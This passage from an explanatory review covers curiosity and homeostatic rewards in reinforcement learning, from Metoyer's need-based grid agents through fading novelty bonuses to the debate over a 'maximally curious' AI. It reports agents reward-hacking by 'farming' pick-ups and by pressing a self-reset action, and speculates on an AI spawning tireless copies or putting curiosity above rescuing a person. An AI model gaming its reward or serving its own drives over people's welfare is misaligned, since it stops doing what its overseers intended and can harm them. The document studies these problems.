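An agent with several needs can also satisfy one and ignore the rest. Some of Metoyer's agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved a need. Metoyer calls this *farming*. None of 20 runs did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

Farming produced a net loss. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers' needs gave them a total of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because they kept the need to pick things up low while the other two stayed at or near their ceilings. The ceilings may have made this behavior easier to learn, since a need that can't get worse adds no further penalty. Metoyer did not test that explanation.

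Whether agents farmed also depended on a training option that rescales the learning signals in each batch to a standard size. With the option off, no agent with refilling needs farmed. Metoyer then tried a fixed bonus for every pick-up, which was not tied to a need and so had no cap on its total. All 20 runs with that bonus farmed it even with the option off, picking up the key about 297 times an episode for a total bonus of about 77. The three needs together are capped at 0.75, which removes that kind of incentive.

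In a second task, agents had to pick up a ball behind a locked door. They repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end. Metoyer had predicted that farming would appear there too.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Animals can find something rewarding even when it doesn't relieve a need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger. Metoyer gave agents a more extreme version of this opportunity by making one of their seven actions, which normally did nothing, set all three needs to zero.

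When agents had an action that let them reset their needs at will, only 2 of 80 runs solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. These runs covered four settings, which combined two growth rates with the training option on or off. In the ball task, the action reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none. Agents with the action also did worse than agents with no needs and only the task reward, solving DoorKey in 1 of 20 runs compared with 11 of 20 in the same setting.

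Metoyer then charged the agents for each use of the action, at a growth rate of 1/160.

| Price per use | Runs that solved the task | Average success during training | Share of steps spent on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 4% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 82% | 0% |
| Action not available | 20 of 20 | 90% | – |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agents again learned the task in every run, although more slowly than without the action. Metoyer tested no values between 0.01 and 0.1, so it isn't clear where in that range the change happens.

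### Satisfied almost by accident

The telescoping sum rules out the natural explanation, that resetting the needs earned more reward than solving the task. The three needs start at 0.5 each, so the total need starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that never reaches the goal can't get more than 0.75 in an episode.

An agent that resets its needs at the start and then takes 17 steps to the goal does much better. It gets 0.75 for the reset and a task reward of about 0.98, which is worth about 0.83 after discounting. The total is a little under 1.58, since the needs grow slightly on the way. The reward therefore favors pressing the reset once or twice and then solving the task.

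Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts by finding the shortest solution to each and calculating what it earned. With the reset action available, the best solution earned at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained agents earned between 0.69 and 0.72, less than half as much. Without the action, at the fastest growth rate, the needs rose so quickly that the shortest path earned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the layouts. But a route that included dropping the key and picking it up again once always earned more than the cap.

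The agents' behaviour was close to random. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which is enough to keep its needs low. The trained agents collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from the needs, so they had very little left to gain there, and they rarely received the much larger reward for reaching the goal. In all but one of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once during training, typically by chance in the first 30,000 of 2 million steps, but very few agents learned to reach it again.

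Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for resetting drowned out the rare reward for the goal while the algorithm was learning. The experiments are consistent with this but don't test it. Whatever the explanation, capping a reward only removes the agent's reason to abandon its task and doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the better behaviour, just as a ceiling on information doesn't make a curious agent moderate.

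### How much weight the tests can bear

All these results come from one author, two tasks on small grids and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that controls how strongly the algorithm favours random behaviour, although the agents with the reset action failed by staying nearly random.

Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses were unsupported. For example, Metoyer expected agents to keep resetting their needs when doing so carried a penalty of 0.1, and to solve the task in about 3 of 20 runs, but they solved it in all 20. Reporting such failures makes the rest more credible, but nobody else can confirm when Metoyer wrote the predictions, because the recorded times are the author's own. Metoyer also ran the check on the 200 layouts after seeing the results.

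The program also had faults. It missed every door change during the first episode of each training environment, and pick-ups and door changes on the last step of an episode. Metoyer can't say how much these faults affected the results.

The failure with the reset action is large and appeared in both tasks, so it is the result most likely to replicate. The evidence on exploration is weaker because it comes from a single task and one weight for each refill rate. The work would be easy to repeat, since the main experiments took less than 13 hours on one desktop-class computer and the code is public. Metoyer also leaves open what happens when an agent can erase its memory of what it has seen, which would make every familiar view new again.

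### Several needs in balance

Researchers also have reasons beyond exploration to want machines with needs that can be met. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that most AI tests reward agents for getting as much of something as they can, while living things need enough and can be harmed by too much. An agent with a target to meet has less to gain from extreme actions, because it gets nothing more for exceeding the target. Pihlakas expects this to reduce cases where an agent pushes a measure so hard that it stops reflecting what people wanted.

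Pihlakas also argues that an agent should have several needs that can't substitute for one another. Drinking a lot doesn't make up for eating nothing. Squaring each shortfall has this effect. Two needs that are each 4 units short add up to 16 + 16 = 32, while one that is 8 units short and one that is fully met add up to 64, so the agent does better by dividing its effort between them. Metoyer's agents had squared needs too, but ceilings limited the penalty for neglecting a need, and the farmers left two needs at their ceilings.

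For goals with no natural limit, such as earning money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns instead of a set point. To test these ideas, Pihlakas built grid worlds where agents have to keep food and drink within a healthy range while collecting gold and silver coins. An agent loses points whenever it has too little or too much in its stomach.

In another of these worlds, food grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce, and never grows back once the agent has eaten it all. An agent that needs new views in a finite world is worse off, because a view it has seen becomes new again only if the agent forgets it. The benchmarks measure food, drink, injury, coins and cooperation, but not novelty, so they offer no direct evidence on whether an agent can keep a need for novelty in balance.

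Pihlakas's scoring penalises an agent at every step it is out of range, while Keramati and Gutkin reward only changes in need. With a discount factor, both favour the same behaviour if they measure need in the same way, because the discounted total of the changes depends only on the starting need and the discounted sum of the needs that follow. But with a factor of 0.99, a penalty at every step makes the same need count 100 times as much relative to the agent's other rewards.

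An agent with bounded needs, which prefers to rest once they are met, might still start a copy of itself that never rests if making the copy took little effort. Its other needs would prevent this only if the harm done by the copy affected them.

In two earlier studies, agents learned more when their curiosity was paired with an opposing drive. In *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation* (2018), an agent learned how its surroundings responded to its actions. It had both a reward for curiosity and a drive to keep its behaviour familiar, and the combination increased the information it gained overall. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) combined the two kinds of motive in agents that could become bored, and these agents consistently learned a better model of their world than other curious agents did. Neither study included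 a need that grew with time, so they provide no evidence about refill rates.

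## Turning curiosity down as an agent learns

The drive in Metoyer's agents had a built-in limit, because a need can't fall below zero. Engineers can also limit a novelty drive from outside by reducing its weight during training. An agent with a novelty bonus usually maximises its task reward plus λ (lambda) times the bonus, where λ is a number the engineer chooses. If λ falls to 0, the agent gets no reward for novelty, even if many states remain unseen.

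### How a permanent bonus distorts behaviour

An agent that maximises task reward plus a novelty bonus may earn less task reward than one that maximises task reward alone. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Stepping on the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. An agent that maximises only the task reward walks straight to the coin, but an agent with a large enough bonus for unvisited squares avoids it, because taking it would end the episode before the agent could visit more squares.

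Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. Putting off the coin by one step lowers its value from 1 to 0.99, so the delay is worthwhile if a new square earns more than about 0.01. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, and it need never run out of new squares, because there are 225 of them and only 200 steps. A lifelong 1/√n bonus would eventually solve the problem by itself, since it drops below 0.01 after 10,000 visits to each square. A bonus like Never Give Up's doesn't solve it, because it starts afresh every episode.

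In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) set up a similar conflict on a small map. A spot at the top gave a task reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there. In every episode, circles appeared at random places along a corridor at the bottom, so the corridor always looked new. Over five runs, an agent with a fixed novelty bonus did worse than an agent with no bonus.

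Choosing λ more carefully doesn't permanently solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried several values on a selection of Atari games, and none helped in all of them. A bonus about as large as the game's own reward greatly improved the score in *James Bond* but lowered it in *Yars' Revenge*.

### Fading the bonus on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance when the bonus will end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang et al., 2025) describes a method in which the weight on the bonus starts at 1 and falls by the same amount each episode until it reaches 0. If that takes 1,000 episodes, the agent gets the equivalent of about 500 episodes of the full bonus, however many states the world has.

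A schedule can also run within a single contest. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained for Lux AI Season 3, a game between two fleets of spaceships that each see only part of the map. At the start of each five-match episode, the game randomly sets some hidden rules, such as which squares score points, and keeps them until the episode ends.

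The agent's bonus is its information gain about those hidden rules, and the weight on this bonus falls by the same amount each match. If the weight were 1 in the first match and 0.2 in the last, it would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in between. This makes sense because a rule the agent learns in the first match can help it in four more, while one it learns in the fifth can help only until that match ends.

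In 500 test episodes, the agent won 72% of its matches, and its win rate was 16 percentage points higher in the fifth match than in the first. A version without the bonus won 66% and improved by 8 points. If the matches were independent, a gap that large between the two improvements would occur by chance about one time in 20. Shih and colleagues also compared the fading bonus only with no bonus, so their results don't show that fading works better than a constant weight.

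*ICPO* (2025) compared schedules for the weight of a bonus used in training language models. The best schedule raised the weight at first and then lowered it. Schedules that started at full strength made the model explore too much at the beginning and perform worse. *CDE* (2025), which gives a language model a bonus for sentences it considers unlikely, typically lowers the weight over training. It also caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, such as a quarter.

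The engineer still has to guess how long the agent will need to explore. If an agent typically needs 1,200 episodes to find the first reward in a game, a schedule that ends after 1,000 will usually remove the bonus too early.

### Letting the score decide

Agent57 replaces the schedule with a controller. It builds on Never Give Up, which spent equal time on each of its 32 policies. Agent57's controller treats the 32 policies as options in a bandit problem and picks one at the start of each episode. It evaluates them only by their recent game scores, so the novelty a policy finds counts only if it leads to points. The policies also differ in their discount factors, which range from 0.99 to 0.9999.

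Agent57 was the first agent of its kind to score above a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. An earlier agent, Never Give Up, had done so on 51. The last game on which Agent57 passed the benchmark was *Skiing*, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, and the speed-up in its title would reduce 78 billion frames to about 390 million.

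The controller accounts for only part of Agent57's performance. On ten difficult games, it improved an agent with no novelty bonus by close to 20%, although in that agent it could adjust only the discount factor. It improved Never Give Up by less. Agent57 also used separate networks to estimate future task reward and future novelty, and without them its performance on the same ten games dropped by more than 20%.

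Whether to turn curiosity down depended on the game. In *Gravitar*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, a curious policy was best at first, and less curious policies did better later in training. In *Hero*, a high weight on novelty was generally best throughout training, so a schedule that always finished at zero would probably have hurt the agent.

### Keeping the bonus only while it does no harm

Chen and colleagues proposed a constraint instead. Their method, *Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization* (EIPO), maximises task reward plus bonus but requires the agent to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy would. That amount is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison.

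The agent's reward at each step is (1 + α) times the task reward, plus the novelty bonus. When the curious policy earns more task reward than the other policy, α falls and novelty counts for relatively more, and when it earns less, α rises. Suppose one action gives a task reward of 0.5 and another gives a bonus of 0.6. The agent prefers the second action when α is 0, but the first when α is 1, because the task reward then counts as 1.

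On the map with the corridor, α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the reward, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO earned more reward than both the agent with a fixed bonus and the agent with none.

The researchers then compared methods on 61 Atari games, with RND as the bonus and at least five training runs for each method and game. The table gives the estimated probability that one method scores higher than another across the games.

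| Comparison | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fixed RND bonus beats task reward alone | 0.49 |
| EIPO beats task reward alone | 0.65 |
| EIPO beats an RND bonus that fades linearly | 0.59 |

A fixed bonus was no better than the task reward alone, since the 95% confidence interval for its probability of winning was 0.46 to 0.52. EIPO was clearly better, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.67, but it still failed to win about a third of the time. Its advantage over a simple fading schedule was smaller.

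EIPO's advantage came mostly from games where curiosity had been a distraction. On the games where RND helped, EIPO's average score, measured relative to the task-only agent, was 436, compared with 427 for an improved version of RND. The confidence intervals ran from about 100 to more than 850, too wide for the difference to mean much. The constraint can have little effect in such games, because when the task-only policy scores almost nothing, as most agents did in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a very curious policy easily does as well.

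In *Carnival*, a drop in α late in training increased the weight on curiosity, and the score jumped at the same time. Chen and colleagues concluded that adjusting the weight as the agent learns would work better than using a single schedule for every game. However, EIPO's gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with another bonus, possibly because EIPO's settings suited RND.

MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was not involved, as saying that children balance the search for information and the search for reward "seamlessly". It also mentions that nobody knows the right way to define curiosity mathematically, a problem that none of these methods addresses.

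### Since 2022

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, changed the policy that EIPO uses for comparison. Engineers often give robots extra rewards as hints, but a hint such as a reward for walking like a person may stop a robot from finding a faster way to move. Lee and colleagues require the agent to do at least as well on the task as a policy trained only on the hints. When the hints are good and the task reward is rare, this is a stricter test than comparing the agent with a task-only policy, which would learn very little. In robot simulations, their method beat a standard algorithm trained on expertly designed hints.

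Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO is not guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, though several other methods are. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts any bonus into a form with this guarantee. One version lets the agent collect its bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step, so that novelty brings no net gain. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues tried this method, a related one and the linear schedule, and none did better than RND alone.

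One method adjusts the bonus only when it would otherwise change which actions look best. The agent can then receive bonuses forever without changing which policies are best. The method outperformed random network distillation (RND) in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The guarantee applies to an ideal version that knows the true value of every action, whereas a real agent has to use its own estimates, which can be wrong.

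Removing intrinsic rewards can harm training. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses these rewards to calculate how the agent should change its behaviour, which introduces some bias. The researchers tried switching to an unbiased calculation during training, abruptly in one version and gradually in two others. All three versions lowered the agent's final performance and made training less stable.

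In the latest work, the curious agent and the useful one are separate models. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, train language models on math problems whose answers a program can check. One model, the explorer, gets a bonus for correct solutions that are unusual. A filter removes wrong, overlong or repetitive solutions and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem. A second model, the student, learns from at most 500 of these solutions per round and then trains on correctness alone. Over four rounds, the weight on the explorer's bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

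The student did better on five mathematics benchmarks than a model trained in the standard way for four times as many steps. When the researchers instead gave the bonus directly to the model they wanted to improve, its solutions became more varied, but it did slightly worse at mathematics and lost some general knowledge. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

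Any method that limits curiosity by monitoring the task reward can miss damage that the reward doesn't measure. As Punjwani and Goldblum note, a language model could forget most of Wikipedia and still get full marks for mathematics. EIPO would turn the curiosity bonus down if the mathematics score fell, but it would not detect the lost knowledge.

### When the world changes

If a better reward appears somewhere the agent no longer visits after the schedule has removed the bonus, the agent can find it only by accident. If the reward is 20 particular moves away and the agent picks among four actions at random, it has about a one in a trillion chance of getting there on one attempt. Shih and colleagues avoid this by restarting the schedule at the start of each episode, the only time the hidden rules change. If the rules changed in the fourth match, the agent would have seen nothing like it in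 training and would probably keep acting on what it had learned in the first three.

Agent57 should cope better for as long as it keeps training. Its controller uses only the last 160 episodes and picks a policy at random half the time, so it tries each of the 32 policies this way two or three times in every 160 episodes. If a curious policy found the new reward, its score would rise and the controller would choose it more often, but the controller can't respond until some policy finds the reward.

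When the environment changes, EIPO's response depends on whether the old reward disappears. Suppose α has risen to 9, so the task reward is multiplied by ten. If the old reward disappears, the bonus guides the agent again. If the old reward still gives 0.5 per step, it counts as 5, and a new place would need a bonus larger than that to attract the agent. Since EIPO compares two policies trained in the same world, it won't turn curiosity up just because both are missing something better. This is a prediction from how the methods work, and Atari games don't test it because their rules don't change during training.

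### Should an advanced AI be curious?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued in online discussions that an agent probably needs something like a curiosity drive early in training to learn in a complex environment. He expects programmers to write one into the reward function of a future AI for that reason. But he would let this innate drive fade to zero after a "childhood", because a capable AI would by then have learned better ways to serve the same purpose.

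He compares this to a person reading a very boring book because it will help with something they really want to do. In the café example, even someone who cared nothing about novelty would do well to try the new café if they had more than about 20 visits ahead. Curiosity that serves another goal has a natural stopping point, but a bonus that rewards novelty for its own sake may not.

Byrnes also thinks an innate curiosity drive makes an AI more dangerous, because the AI might satisfy it at the expense of things people value. In his example, an AI that should be rescuing him from a fire is torn because it would like to know how people behave when they are burning.

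Another participant objected that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might never notice a fire hose nearby. Byrnes replied that a chess program doesn't need a built-in desire to protect its queen, since it can learn from experience that losing the queen is bad. His reply works if the AI can tell when it needs to know more. The agents in this section can't yet do that, since extra curiosity still helped them late in training in some games.

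Elon Musk has proposed the opposite. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he said it would try to build a "maximally curious" AI. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people, because humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), though he acknowledges that Musk seems very concerned about the dangers of AI. Byrnes recommends Alexander's examples of how an AI's curiosity could conflict with people's welfare.

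Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he 'hopes AI is nice to us'* (2026) reports that Musk said this in August 2026 in reply to an investor who had warned that nobody can create God and keep him on a leash. The article describes xAI's aim as building truth-seeking systems that better understand the universe. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* objects that people mostly value truth because it helps them reach other goals, so wanting an AI to seek truth leaves open what it would use the truth for.

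### Would people stay interesting?

Musk's plan depends on the AI staying interested in people, and local satiation makes that doubtful. If the AI had a 1/√n bonus and treated all people as one kind of thing, then after meeting 8 billion people it would get a bonus of about 0.00001 for meeting another, compared with 1 for the first example of something completely new. If it treated each person as a separate state, it would get a bonus of 1 for every newborn child, but also for every rock with a different shape.

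An AI that seeks understanding would be better at ignoring rocks, but it could also lose interest in people. Schmidhuber, who proposed compression progress, expects curious machines to lose interest in what they have understood. Such an AI may also need fewer people to learn about humanity than Musk hopes. A random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate, to within one percentage point, what share of humanity holds a given opinion.

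The best case for Musk is that people keep inventing things, so a changing culture could supply new information indefinitely, like the lamp that resets every 1,000 steps. An information seeker also has a reason not to destroy a source it is still learning from, just as the agent in the earlier example left the lever that might trap it until last. But this protects people only while the AI can learn more from them than from any other use of the same land and energy. Musk compares a world with humanity to one without it, but the AI could also compare humanity with simulated people, redesigned people or something no one has imagined.

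Being interested in others also doesn't guarantee treating them well. The psychologists who watched monkeys open doors to get a view found the monkeys very interesting but kept them in dim quarters. An AI that tired of people's ordinary lives would have a motive to make those lives stranger.

### Can the taste outlast the reward?

Byrnes's plan has the opposite weakness. Setting the bonus to zero removes a reward, but the habits that reward produced remain in the network until further training changes them. For example, Shih and colleagues tested their agent for 500 episodes after training, when the bonus no longer shaped it, and it still improved more from match to match than the version trained without the bonus.

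Further training removes habits that clearly lower the task reward. A small loss of reward can take thousands of tries to detect, as with the two options whose payoffs differed by only 0.01. A habit that doesn't lower the reward in training might never disappear. Yudkowsky's account of the human taste for novelty is similar.

An agent with a habit of exploring may still not want novelty. It might explore only in situations like those it trained in, or only because it expects to find something useful. To tell these cases apart, researchers could fade out the bonus, keep training until the agent scored as well as one that never had a bonus, and then put both agents in an unfamiliar world where looking at something new meant giving up a little task reward. If the first agent gave up that reward more often, even when the discovery couldn't help it, its taste for novelty would have lasted after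 the bonus was gone.

The same uncertainty affects Musk's plan, since rewarding curiosity might produce some other desire. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Its example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok read that instruction before each conversation, so the episode is weak evidence about what rewards do in training. But after trying to fix the behaviour by changing the instructions, Musk complained that the problem was in the underlying model.
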